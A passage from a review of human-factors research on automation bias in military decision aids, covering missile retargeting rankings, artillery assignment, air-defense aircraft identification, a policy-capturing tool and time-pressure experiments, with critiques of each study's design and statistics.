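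False alarms are likely to be worse when they are frequent and slow to check, as with Dixon's gauge, or when they clutter the scene the operator is searching, as with Monfort's icons. Misses are likely to be worse when a busy operator can check an alert quickly but has little time to search without one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), for example, miss-prone alerts on a cockpit display that warned of other aircraft appeared to hurt performance, while an alarm with four false alerts for every miss improved it.

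Even when the aid's sensitivity stays the same, the time needed for each check can determine whether a lower threshold is worthwhile. The drilling aid with the lowest threshold caught 12 more hostile contacts but gave 114 more false alerts. If the operator can dismiss a false alert in five seconds, each additional hostile contact requires about 48 seconds of checking. If dismissing one takes 30 seconds, that rises to nearly five minutes, during which the operator may miss something else.

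Monfort and colleagues note that some sensors under development will let soldiers adjust the threshold. A soldier who would rather check a false alert than miss an enemy has reason to lower it. If the picture then fills with false icons, as it did in the tank search, the soldier could miss more real threats, even without trusting the aid any less.

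## Missile retargeting and sensor-to-shooter simulations

After an operator has found and identified a target, someone has to choose a weapon for it. The chain from detection to firing is known as *sensor to shooter*. A computer can help with the choice by working out which weapons are in range, ranking them, or naming the one to use. Researchers can use this task to directly compare information automation with decision automation, because both kinds of aid can use the same data about the same targets.

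### Redirecting a missile in flight

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the US Navy can fire at a target about 1,000 miles away. In the early 2000s the Navy was designing a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, that a controller could redirect after launch. A single strike might involve up to 128 missiles. Some missiles might circle until a target appeared, such as an air-defense launcher that could be located only once it started transmitting. The job was new, so there were no experienced controllers to study.

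In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain examined how much of missile retargeting to automate. They diagrammed the steps from noticing a new target to redirecting a missile, and what the controller has to know at each step. They assigned the computer to find the missiles that could be used against the target, because this step follows fixed rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel and the right warhead. Choosing the best of those missiles is harder to automate, because an algorithm may not account for everything the controller knows. For example, the controller may know that intelligence officers expect another target soon, or that one missile's communications are failing.

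They tested whether a ranking would help with this choice. Seventy engineering students at the University of Virginia had about an hour and a half of training, and the 64 who passed a quiz on the symbols took part. Each student made two decisions, one with a ranking and one without, in an order that varied between students. A decision had four steps:

1. The experimenters described the situation aloud and projected a map of missiles and targets.
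2. The student received a printed table with a row for each missile and a column for each target. In the new target's column, a number showed how much time remained to redirect that missile, and an empty cell meant that it could not be redirected there.
3. If the student had the aid, a circle beside each of three candidate missiles showed how well it suited the new target, from white for a poor fit to black for the best.
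4. The student circled a missile on the paper, while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch.

The ranking algorithm used the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling. For the aided decision, half of the students also received intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its top choice wrong.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001), but it had no significant effect on overall accuracy (p = .222). When they had the aid, however, students given a wrong ranking chose the right missile less often than those given a correct one (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain took this to suggest that the aid "induces a bias and should be redesigned or not used", but acknowledged that their tests of accuracy did not establish cause and effect.

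That caution is justified because the students with the wrong ranking also had a harder problem. They had to combine the intelligence with the table, and some would probably have chosen the wrong missile even without the misleading circles. The experimenters report no comparison with students who received the same intelligence but no ranking, so their results don't separate the effect of the wrong ranking from that of the harder problem.

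Cummings and Guerlain also used McNemar's test for a comparison it doesn't suit. The test compares two answers from the same person, leaving out everyone who was right both times or wrong both times and checking whether the rest split evenly. It suits the comparison between decisions with and without the aid, because every student made both. But each student saw either a correct ranking or a wrong one, so comparing the two rankings involves separate groups of 32 with no natural pairs, and the p-value of .024 doesn't have its usual meaning. The difference between the groups may still have been large. An ordinary chi-square test would give a similar value if, for example, 28 students were right in one group and 20 in the other.

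The rankings could have affected accuracy despite the overall result. Half of them were wrong, so the benefit of correct rankings could have canceled out the harm from wrong ones. An aid that was right nine times in ten could have improved overall accuracy even if each wrong ranking did just as much harm.

The decision times may be better evidence of bias. Students who had extra intelligence should have taken longer if they weighed it against the ranking. Yet decision times did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect rankings, as one would expect if many students simply picked the missile with the black circle. This is only a guess, because the experimenters did not record what students considered. Experienced controllers might also behave differently from students making a single aided decision. In fault-management experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, people who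 had never seen an aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

The design team left the ranking out of its next prototype. The computer found the missiles that could reach the new target and displayed the time remaining for each, and the controller chose among them without a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain planned to reconsider recommendations once they knew more about how people chose. They describe the choice without a ranking as level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person does everything. But a table that lists every suitable missile is closer to level 2, so the experiment compared two kinds of computer help and had no unaided condition.

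The team gave up a well-established gain in speed to avoid a suspected loss of accuracy. That choice is defensible for a weapon that costs about a million dollars and can kill the wrong people. But slow decisions also carry a risk, because each number in the table is a deadline, and a controller who misses it loses the use of that missile.

### Assigning artillery to enemy units

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published a more detailed comparison in 2007, with 18 participants and a simulated command post. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used the same task and describe it fully. A map shows three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters. In their version, each trial with the aid went as follows:

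1. The aid recommended a pairing, such as "E2-A3", which meant that artillery unit A3 should engage enemy unit E2.
2. The participant could check the pairing against the map. Only artillery could engage, and only an enemy within 20 km. The closest pair had priority, and in a tie the unit nearest to headquarters did.
3. The participant could also click an "Information" button to see the distances between the recommended units and headquarters.
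4. The participant had to choose an enemy and an artillery unit within ten seconds of the start, and then a new map appeared.

As in the flight-monitoring experiment, participants could always have caught a wrong recommendation given enough time, because the map contained everything they needed. But with three enemies and six artillery units, they had only ten seconds to compare 18 possible pairs.

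In the 2007 experiment, Rovira and her co-authors tested one form of information automation and three forms of decision automation, each at two levels of reliability. The decision aids differed in how much of the choice they made for the participant. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every kind of aid improved performance when it was right. When an aid was wrong, participants made less accurate decisions than they did without one, and the drop was largest when the aid recommended a single best engagement. At the higher reliability, wrong decision advice reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At the lower reliability, both reduced accuracy.

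The result at the higher reliability is easier to explain. Someone who receives information such as distances still has to compare the options and may notice that a number doesn't fit the map, whereas someone who receives a recommendation can act on it without looking at any distances. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts that acting without checking will become a habit if the aid is nearly always right.

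The result at the lower reliability is harder to explain, because people who often see an aid fail should check it more, which should reduce the harm from either kind of error. Participants may have tried to check and run out of time. A participant who no longer trusts the displayed information has to work from the map alone, after spending part of the trial reading the display.

Another possible explanation is statistical. The less reliable aids were wrong more often, which gave the researchers more trials to measure the effect of an error. With 18 participants and few failures at the higher reliability, they could easily have missed a modest drop in performance there, so wrong information may have impaired performance at both levels.

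### How much harm the wrong recommendations did

Parasuraman and colleagues' 2012 experiment gives a better idea of the size of these effects, because it had 100 participants. The researchers chose them by genotype to study individual differences, so they are not a random sample. Each participant completed 50 trials alone, then 50 with an aid that was always right, and then 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. These are the averages for the two equal groups:

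| Condition | Correct engagements |
|---|---|
| No aid | 83% |
| 80% reliable aid, recommendation right | 91% |
| 80% reliable aid, recommendation wrong | 81% |
| 80% reliable aid, all trials | 89% |

In the artillery task, wrong recommendations misled participants at most 19% of the time, whereas students in Skitka's flight-monitoring experiment followed wrong directives 65% of the time. Over 200 trials, the average participant in the artillery task made about 15 errors when the recommendation was correct and fewer than eight when it was wrong. Counting only the errors that followed wrong recommendations would therefore miss about two-thirds of the total, though some of the 15 may have been trials on which time ran out.

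Participants with the 80% reliable aid also scored 89%, better than either they or the aid did alone. Someone who copied the aid on some trials and ignored it on others, regardless of whether it was right, would have scored between 80% and 83%. Participants must therefore have relied on the aid selectively, improved with practice, or both. Practice could explain part of the gain because everyone did the unaided trials first.

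Participants rarely clicked the "Information" button when the recommendation was right, but at least one of the two groups clicked it considerably more when the recommendation was wrong. They could not have known which recommendations to check unless something on the map had already made them suspicious. This suggests that they were not accepting the aid's answer without looking at the map.

Participants were most accurate, at about 94%, with the perfectly reliable aid, and almost none of them checked its recommendations. Skipping the checks was efficient as long as the aid stayed perfect, but participants had heard only that it was "highly but not perfectly reliable", so they had reason to believe it could fail.

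### When a recommendation is worth its risks

A wrong recommendation can do more harm than wrong information and still come from the more useful aid. Suppose that two aids for the artillery task have these effects on the operator's accuracy. The figures are invented:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Overall, 60% reliable | Overall, 80% reliable | Overall, 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid that recommends an engagement | 94% | 70% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
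| Aid that lists distances | 90% | 82% | 86.8% | 88.4% | 89.6% |

The recommendation lowers accuracy by 12 points more than the list of distances when the aid is wrong, but raises it by four points more when the aid is right. It therefore produces fewer total errors if the aid is right more than 75% of the time. A designer who wants to minimize total errors should prefer the recommendation at 80% reliability, even though its added harm when wrong is three times its added benefit when right.

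In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested how pilots handled in-flight icing with two kinds of decision aid. One showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do about it. Manzey and colleagues report that both aids improved performance when accurate and made it worse than unaided performance when inaccurate, especially the aid that recommended an action. According to Cummings and Guerlain, Sarter and Schroeder advised designers to present information without recommending actions unless the aid was perfectly reliable.

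No targeting aid is perfectly reliable, so this rule would exclude all recommendations. The example shows that the rule can increase the total number of errors. The rule is easier to defend if the errors that follow wrong recommendations, such as attacks on the wrong unit, are much more serious than other errors.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control, full automation and partial automation in a flight simulation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots tracked less accurately under manual control than with either form of automation, and they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The paper recommends leaving the final weapon release to the pilot.

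Pilots stayed more alert on these measures when they had to decide whether to fire, but the results don't show whether they would have noticed if the computer had identified the wrong target. A pilot who makes the firing decision but accepts the computer's identification can still act on its most serious errors.

### Showing what a recommendation depends on

Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tried to keep the benefits of automated recommendations while helping people recognize when one might be wrong. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 participants redirected surveillance assets, such as aircraft carrying sensors, by replanning their routes at short notice. They worked either without an aid, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with one that also showed the current state of factors that affected the recommendation's reliability.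 The aids were right 80% of the time, and the task was either easy or demanding.

Participants achieved better surveillance coverage with correct automation than they did by hand. Their performance suffered when the automation was wrong, and the contextual information offset only part of the loss, so the researchers' conclusion that such information "helps overcome the costs" of imperfect automation is a little generous. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the study had only 17 participants.

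The idea is promising because contextual information can direct people to a particular weakness. For example, if a display shows that the weather report behind a recommended route is six hours old, the operator knows what to check. An estimate that the route has a 60% chance of being the best wouldn't reveal this. In the Australian experiment, undergraduates choosing between uncrewed vehicles benefited in a similar way from seeing how their aid had reached its advice, but not from seeing its confidence.

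The Tomahawk ranking failed because its algorithm did not account for intelligence about the situation that the students had. A note beside the circles listing what the ranking left out might have prompted them to consider it. Unlike the general explanation in the 2003 slide experiments, such a note should change how much people rely on the ranking only when they know something it leaves out. Nobody appears to have tested this with the Tomahawk task.

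### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on military, aviation, process-control and other tasks. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The steps of a task were, in order, gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given step or also took over a later one.

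Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one, treating them as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation that is 1 if performance always improved with more automation, −1 if it always got worse, and 0 if there was no consistent direction. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with performance when the aid worked, and −0.34 with performance after it broke down and people had to take over. The researchers named this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees have farther to fall.

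The trade-off seemed sharpest between aids that analyze information and aids that choose an action. Six experiments included both types, among them the 2007 artillery experiment and an earlier comparison by Crocoll and Coury. Their average correlations were 0.68 with a working aid and −0.90 after a breakdown. This appears to be strong evidence for information automation.

The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only two of the six experiments contributed a result for performance after a breakdown, and both were fault-management experiments from Manzey's group in Berlin. The correlation also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a small but significant drop in performance counts as much as a very large one.

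More importantly, taking over from an aid that has stopped working is a different task from noticing that its advice is wrong. An operator knows there is a problem when the screen goes blank, but may not realize that a plausible recommendation is wrong. The meta-analysis used only the routine performance and workload results from the 2007 artillery experiment, so its evidence for the trade-off does not include that experiment's finding about wrong advice. It used only the routine performance results from the icing experiment.

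Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off applies to experts. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used people with relevant expertise. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise made a difference, but three experiments are too few to settle the question. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators carry out realistic control tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no trade-off. The result fits their earlier argument that simple and complex systems differ in kind.

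Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator experiment was not a proper test. A null result from expert crews is hard to interpret anyway, because experts are scarce and a small sample can miss a real effect. But the meta-analysis's evidence from students can't fill that gap. Neither side's evidence shows how an experienced weapons controller would respond to a wrong recommendation.

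Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiments also complicate the case against decision automation. They compared three aids: one that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the necessary repairs, and one that carried out the repairs after the participant approved them. Participants had trouble taking over manually after using the most automated aid, consistent with the lumberjack effect. But automation bias did not depend on the degree of automation, and participants followed wrong diagnoses even when they had to perform every action themselves.

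An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which used a similar task, suggested that more automation can make people more careful. Participants spent more time checking the aid's diagnosis when the aid would act on it unless vetoed than when they had to act themselves. The two conditions also differed in time pressure, and there were strong practice effects, so the difference may not be due to the level of automation. Still, operators have more reason to check a diagnosis when they know that an error will lead directly to action.

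The artillery and fault-management results may be compatible, because "information automation" covers very different kinds of help. A list of distances leaves the operator to compare the options, whereas a diagnosis is already a conclusion, and the correct repair follows from it with little further reasoning. Manzey's least automated aid gave the same wrong diagnosis as the other two, so participants had the same diagnosis to check with all three. If this explanation is right, automation bias depends on how much reasoning the aid leaves to the operator, and not only on whether it names an action.

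The icing experiment only partly fits this explanation. Both aids told pilots where the ice was, and wrong output from either did harm, but the harm was greater when the aid also made a recommendation. In targeting, a symbol that labels a radar track hostile counts as information automation because it recommends no action. Yet if the rules of engagement allow a crew to fire at hostile aircraft, the label largely determines whether the crew fires.

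## Air-defense and aircraft identification simulations

An air-defense crew identifies each radar track from several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. In laboratory simulations of this task, a participant watches a map on which moving symbols represent aircraft. Selecting a symbol shows the aircraft's speed, altitude and course, and whether it has answered an electronic identification query. The participant labels the aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown, and in some experiments also decides whether to engage it before it comes too close.

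In Ralston's invented figures, hostile aircraft are three times as likely as others to fly fast and low, twice as likely to head toward the ship, and 2.25 times as likely to leave the query unanswered. If these cues are independent, all three together multiply the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 13.5. The probability that it is hostile is then 93% in a simulation where half of the aircraft are hostile, but 12% where only one in a hundred is.

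Time is short even without an artificial deadline. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute. If it appears 80 nautical miles away and the crew must decide before it is within 20, they have seven and a half minutes. With 30 such aircraft on the screen, that allows 15 seconds for each. Labels also go out of date, because an aircraft that looked harmless may leave its air lane, turn toward the ship or switch on a radar used to aim weapons. People watching these displays often miss such changes.

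### A label or a recommendation

In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury compared two kinds of decision aid for identifying aircraft and deciding whether to engage them. One group of participants received only an aircraft's status, another received a recommendation about what to do, and a third received both. The three groups benefited about equally when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance suffered more among participants who had received recommendations than among those who had received only the status.

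If the gains really were equal, adding the recommendation could only do harm, so a designer would have no reason to include it at any level of reliability. But a small experiment can easily miss a small difference, and with a very reliable aid, even a slightly larger gain could outweigh the added harm, as in the invented artillery example.

Wrong labels did less harm than wrong recommendations, which suggests that participants did not treat a "hostile" label as an instruction to fire. They probably still did some reasoning of their own between reading the label and engaging the aircraft. A real crew might lose that protection if one person checks the speed and altitude and another, who sees only the label, gives the order to fire.

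### Telling the operator where to look

When dozens of tracks are on the screen, an aid can influence an operator before it identifies anything, by making some aircraft easier to notice than others. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) wrote in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* that computers able to support higher-level thinking had cast doubt on the usual assumptions about which jobs belong to people and which to machines. An *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, could handle the routine aircraft and send the doubtful ones to the operator.

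Adelman and colleagues (1993) tested several interfaces for a real-time expert system in *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*. Their results supported the principle that the interface should direct operators' attention to where it is most needed. However, with such an interface, operators did worse on less critical but still important cases than they did with one that let them choose where to look.

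Chen's tank gunners faced the same trade-off when a vibrating belt helped them find armed soldiers but they noticed fewer civilians. It may be more dangerous in air defense because priorities change quickly. An aircraft approaching at 480 knots that deserves little attention at 60 miles is 20 miles away five minutes later. An operator who has been following the computer's list may then have to judge the aircraft without having watched its behavior.

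Adelman and colleagues also let some operators create their own rules, which improved performance with every interface. A rule allows an operator to settle many similar cases with one decision, such as treating slow aircraft in a certain corridor as friendly. A mistake in the rule would affect all of those cases, and the operator might have no reason to look at them again.

St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tried a gentler way of guiding attention. Twenty-seven experienced US Navy users monitored a crowded airspace in a realistic simulation and responded defensively to serious threats. An algorithm continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The dimmed aircraft stayed on the screen, so users could still find and examine any that the algorithm had underrated.

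Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% timelier with a display that dimmed low-threat tracks than with an ordinary display, and the benefit was greatest for threats toward the edges of the screen. If a response that used to take a minute took 45 seconds, an aircraft flying at 480 knots would be two miles farther away when the crew acted. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the new display. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* evaluated a display that dimmed low-threat tracks in the same way to reduce users' workload.

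More important for automation bias, the Navy users spot-checked the algorithm's ratings instead of simply trusting them. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats (the 2004 conference paper reports no effect). If they had simply ignored the dimmed aircraft, they would probably have missed the threats among them.

An overall comparison could still hide some of those misses. If the algorithm wrongly dimmed one threat in ten, and users overlooked half of those, the total number of threats they identified would fall by only about 5%. To measure omission errors properly, a researcher would need to compare how often users caught the wrongly dimmed aircraft with how often they caught the same aircraft on the ordinary display.

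Spot-checking also takes time to work. A user who checks a random quarter of the dimmed aircraft every minute has a 25% chance of finding a particular threat in the first minute and a 76% chance of finding it within five, by which time it is 40 miles closer. Experienced users presumably do better because they don't choose at random. They may look first at dimmed aircraft that are close or have just changed course.

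### Understanding how an aid goes wrong

Ann Bisantz and Younho Seong's *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) examined whether what people know about the cause of a decision aid's failures affects how far they trust and use it. The results partly supported their account of the factors involved. It makes sense for the cause to matter, because an enemy who interferes with a radar will try to make it fail on the most important tracks, while a worn component may fail on any track. The same average reliability would therefore justify less trust when an enemy is causing the failures.

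Their later experiment, *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), gave people more specific help. Participants identified aircraft with aids of varying quality, and some of them received information about the aid based on the *lens model*, a way of analyzing judgments that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The model treats a judgment as a weighted combination of cues, such as speed and altitude, and compares the weights with those that would best predict the truth. Leaving out a term that is often small, it gives the correlation between an aid's estimates and the truth as:

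accuracy = G × R_e × R_s

R_e is how well the cues predict the truth, R_s is how consistently the aid applies its own weights, and G is how closely those weights match the best ones. All three usually lie between 0 and 1.

Under this formula, two aids can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. If R_e is 0.9, a perfectly consistent aid with a G of 0.67 will have an accuracy of 0.6, and so will an aid with ideal weights and an R_s of 0.67. The first aid may always give altitude too much weight, and an operator who knows this can correct for it. The second aid's errors are random, so knowing how it works doesn't help predict them.

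Participants who received information about the aid performed significantly better than those who did not, and their trust matched the aid's quality more closely. They could also compensate for a poor aid. These results are more encouraging than those of Dzindolet's 2003 slide studies, in which explaining why the aid might err increased dependence on it whether or not that dependence was warranted. They fit better with the experiments in which people benefited from seeing the reasoning or conditions behind a recommendation.

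The feedback may also have improved performance by improving people's unaided judgment. Someone who learns how an aid weighs speed and altitude, and how accurate its estimates turn out to be, may also learn to weigh those cues without it. Testing everyone afterwards with the aid switched off would separate this effect from a better understanding of the aid's faults. Both would help a crew, but a software update could make only the knowledge of the aid's faults out of date.

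### An aid that learns from its user

Most of the aids in these experiments have their own method for classifying targets, but the Cognitive Shadow, a tool developed in Canada, learns from the people it is meant to help. *Cognitive shadow* (Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury, 2013) describes the tool's use of *policy capturing*, which means fitting a statistical or machine-learning model to a person's past decisions. The model then predicts what that person would normally decide in a new case, and the tool warns of a probable error if the actual decision is different.

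The idea is that experts often know how to judge a case but apply their knowledge inconsistently because they are tired, distracted or hurried. A model trained on an operator's past judgments is consistent, so it may catch a slip, but it can't catch an error the operator makes every time. If an operator always treats a missing identification reply as hostile, the model will learn to do the same and will give no warning when the operator mislabels an airliner with a broken transponder. If the operator takes the absence of a warning as confirmation, the tool could make the habit harder to correct.

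Most of the warnings can be false even when the operator's usual judgment is perfect. Suppose an operator classifies 1,000 aircraft as hostile or not and makes random slips on 50 of them.

| How often the model matches the operator's usual judgment | Slips that trigger a warning | Correct answers that trigger a warning | Warnings that are justified | Errors if the operator obeys every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
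| 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 100 |
| 98% | 49 | 19 | 72% | 20 |

With the 90% model, an operator who followed every warning would make twice as many errors as one working alone. The tool helps in this case only if the operator treats a warning as a reason to look again and can then tell whether it was correct.

Lafond, Labonté and colleagues (2020) used an aircraft threat evaluation simulation to compare two modes of a decision aid with each other and with no support. In "recommendation" mode, the aid gives its answer before the operator decides, and in "shadowing" mode, it responds afterward. Shadowing prevents the shortcut that Dzindolet described in her slide experiments, because the operator decides before seeing the aid's response. It can still cause commission errors if a false warning leads the operator to abandon a correct answer. It also cannot help with a track that the operator never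 labels, unless the aid is designed to detect missing decisions as well as unusual ones.

### What the people it will learn from get wrong

Current work on the tool uses ships instead of aircraft in an otherwise similar task. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) report the first phase, in which nobody had an aid. They analyzed data from 35 people recruited at Université Laval, nearly 90% of them students. After a training session, each person completed three 12-minute scenarios with 30 vessels in each. Each vessel had seven features that could look suspicious, such as whether its tracking signal was on. A vessel with up to two suspicious features was friendly, one with three or four was uncertain, and one with five or more was suspect. The features changed a third and two-thirds of the way through, so participants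 had to keep checking.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classifications that were correct | 80% | 77% | 85% |
| Friendly vessels labeled friendly | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Suspect vessels labeled suspect | 71% | 60% | 75% |
| "Suspect" labels that were correct | 95% | 96% | 93% |

Participants almost never confused a friendly vessel with a suspect one, but they often labeled suspect vessels as uncertain and uncertain vessels as friendly. Schulze and her co-authors call this a "conservative decision strategy" that avoids overstating threats. This explanation is surprising because the task had a fixed counting rule. Forgetting the rule can't be the main reason either, since participants labeled only 73% of suspect vessels correctly in training, when they had the rule in front of them.

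Some participants may not have rechecked vessels they had already labeled. If a vessel had two suspicious features at the start and five later, anyone who did not reopen it would leave it labeled friendly. This would look like leniency if vessels tended to become more suspicious over time. The researchers also recorded how long participants took to notice critical changes, which could help distinguish leniency from a failure to recheck.

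The difference matters for the next phase, in which the Cognitive Shadow will recommend a classification whenever a participant selects a vessel. If participants are too lenient, a good recommendation could correct them. If they aren't looking, the recommendation will come too late, because it appears only after they select the vessel. They would then need something closer to St John's dimmed symbols, or a signal that a vessel had changed.

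Schulze and colleagues also collected these data to train the tool. A model trained on the judgments of people who underrate a quarter or more of suspect vessels could learn to underrate them too. It would then make the same errors as the participants, and would be least likely to warn them when they most needed it. Researchers would also have trouble attributing these errors to automation bias, because many participants would have made them unaided.

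### Predicting when the aid will be wrong

The Canadian researchers are adding a second model, called a *meta-model*, that learns to predict, from the attributes of a situation, when the first model tends to be right. Schulze and colleagues describe its output as a score between 0 and 1 that an operator can use to decide whether to rely on the recommendation. In the third phase of their study, each recommendation will come with a confidence value.

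The meta-model can predict only errors that follow a pattern, such as mistakes about vessels whose tracking signal is off. It is therefore an automated version of what Bisantz and Seong's participants learned about their aid, and like them, it can't predict random errors. Because there are three possible labels, an operator warned that the recommendation is probably wrong still has to examine the vessel to determine which of the other two is right.

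It also needs data on which of the first model's past answers were correct. The counting rule determines this in the simulation, but at sea an operator may never find out whether a vessel that sailed away was hostile. Researchers could use experts' opinions instead, but the score would then predict agreement with the experts, and would be high whenever the model made the same mistake as the experts.

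Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada's sovereignty together* (2026) reports that research on the tool's self-monitoring is still under way. Results from the laboratory go to designers at Thales, which is developing the tool, and defense scientist Aren Hunter speaks of validating the results with "the operational community".

### Unflagged threats and ordinary traffic

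Omission errors are harder to study in air defense than commission errors. Crocoll and Coury, like Bisantz and Seong, examined how people identified aircraft when an aid's output was wrong or poor. They did not examine whether people overlooked a hostile track that the aid had failed to flag. Adelman's less critical cases and St John's dimmed aircraft come closer to testing this, because in both experiments the display drew attention away from something that could matter. Schulze and colleagues recorded vessels that participants failed to classify, but the experiment had no aid that could have caused those omissions.

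Realistic traffic is even rarer in these experiments. Most aircraft near a warship or missile battery are friendly or civilian, and mistaking one for a threat can be catastrophic. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board for a fighter and shot it down. None of the experiments appears to have used a share of hostile contacts similar to that in peacetime airspace. Based on the published error rates, suspect vessels made up roughly a quarter of all classifications in Schulze's first two scenarios, if participants classified every vessel. St John's crowded airspace was probably more realistic in this respect.

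Rare misses by an aid are hard to study in the laboratory, partly because they take so long to occur. If 1% of aircraft are hostile and the aid misses 5% of those, a participant will meet one unflagged hostile aircraft in every 2,000 aircraft on average. At 15 seconds per aircraft, that takes more than eight hours. Experimenters can shorten the wait by adding hostile aircraft or making the aid miss more of them, but either change gives participants much more reason to keep looking than an operator has after weeks of watching airliners with an aid that has not yet missed anything.

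## Experiments that shorten the time to decide

An air-defense crew with fifteen seconds to identify each of thirty aircraft can't examine every one closely. The usual hypothesis is that people depend more on their aid when they are short of time, because accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. Even without a deadline, students in the Tomahawk experiment chose a missile faster when they had a ranking. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to give people the same task with more time and with less, and compare how they use the aid.

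Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, write that people cope with a deadline by working faster, ignoring the information that seems least important, or searching less. An aid makes it easy to search less because it supplies an answer. But the paper also cites evidence that people under pressure tend to stick to one method, even a poor one. Someone used to working by hand might therefore keep doing so and rely on the aid no more than before.

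### Unable to check, or no longer checking

A deadline may leave people no time to check the automated aid, or they may stop checking even though they still could. In both cases they accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias excludes anyone without a reasonable chance to check, so it covers only the second case.

If a shorter look halves d′ from 1.5 to 0.75 for the operator whose aid flags 80% of targets and 20% of non-targets, the operator's accuracy alone would fall from 77% to 65%. With ideal use of the aid, accuracy would fall from 85% to about 80%, the aid's own accuracy. The best shift of the criterion would double from 0.92 to 1.85, so an ideal user would follow 93% of the aid's false alerts instead of 57%. Anyone who counted only commission errors could mistake this change for a large increase in bias.

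If the operator's d′ had stayed at 1.5, the same increase would have been bias. So it matters how much people can see in the time allowed, which varies a great deal between tasks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people judged whether faces matched. They were right about 60% of the time after 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time after two seconds or with no limit. A two-second limit would do little to justify deferring to an aid in that experiment, but other studies cited in the paper found that people did worse with two seconds than with eight or more.

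### Replanning a missile strike

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Boussemart and his co-authors asked 18 people, mostly students, to assign missiles on several ships to a list of missions. They analyzed the data from 16 of them. There were more missions than missiles, and each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Within those rules, participants were to cover the most important missions first, prefer missiles with a high chance of hitting, and use ships that were due back in port soon.

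Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or ask the computer for a complete plan, which they could then edit. The computer's plan is a single recommendation, level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though it appeared only on request. It always satisfied the rules on warheads and navigation but was usually not the best plan available, and the experimenters told participants this.

Each participant completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' order of importance, leaving participants 90 seconds to replan. The odds of making more calls to the computer were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall performance nor the sequences of actions participants used to solve the problem differed significantly between the scenarios.

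The doubling has a simpler explanation than the hypothesis, because the new orders gave participants a second plan to make. Someone who asked for the computer's help once per plan would have called it twice as often without depending on it any more. Calls did not differ between the scenarios in the first three and a half minutes, so the increase came after the orders changed, which is consistent with both explanations. A better comparison would change the orders in both scenarios and allow five more minutes in one of them.

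The extra calls to the algorithm weren't errors either. Participants received no wrong advice, and asking for an adequate plan is sensible when 90 seconds is too short to build a good one by hand. The participant with the best score under time pressure trusted the algorithm, called it after the new orders and then reassigned a pair of missiles.

Participants' comments afterward suggest that some relied on the computer too little. Several realized they should have used it after the orders changed, but had felt too rushed to think of it. Others had refused to use it throughout because they expected to do better by hand, and the change in orders seemed to hurt them most. An experienced US Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, accepted the computer's plan as good enough and barely changed his approach under pressure. These are anecdotes from a small experiment in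 which participants had little training, but they fit the idea that a deadline strengthens operators' existing habits.

### Deadlines that improve performance

If people neglect good aids, as they did in the slide experiments, a deadline could help by pushing them to accept the advice. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, using a simulated drone task in which participants searched for targets with an aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more. Their overall performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when its reliability was low.

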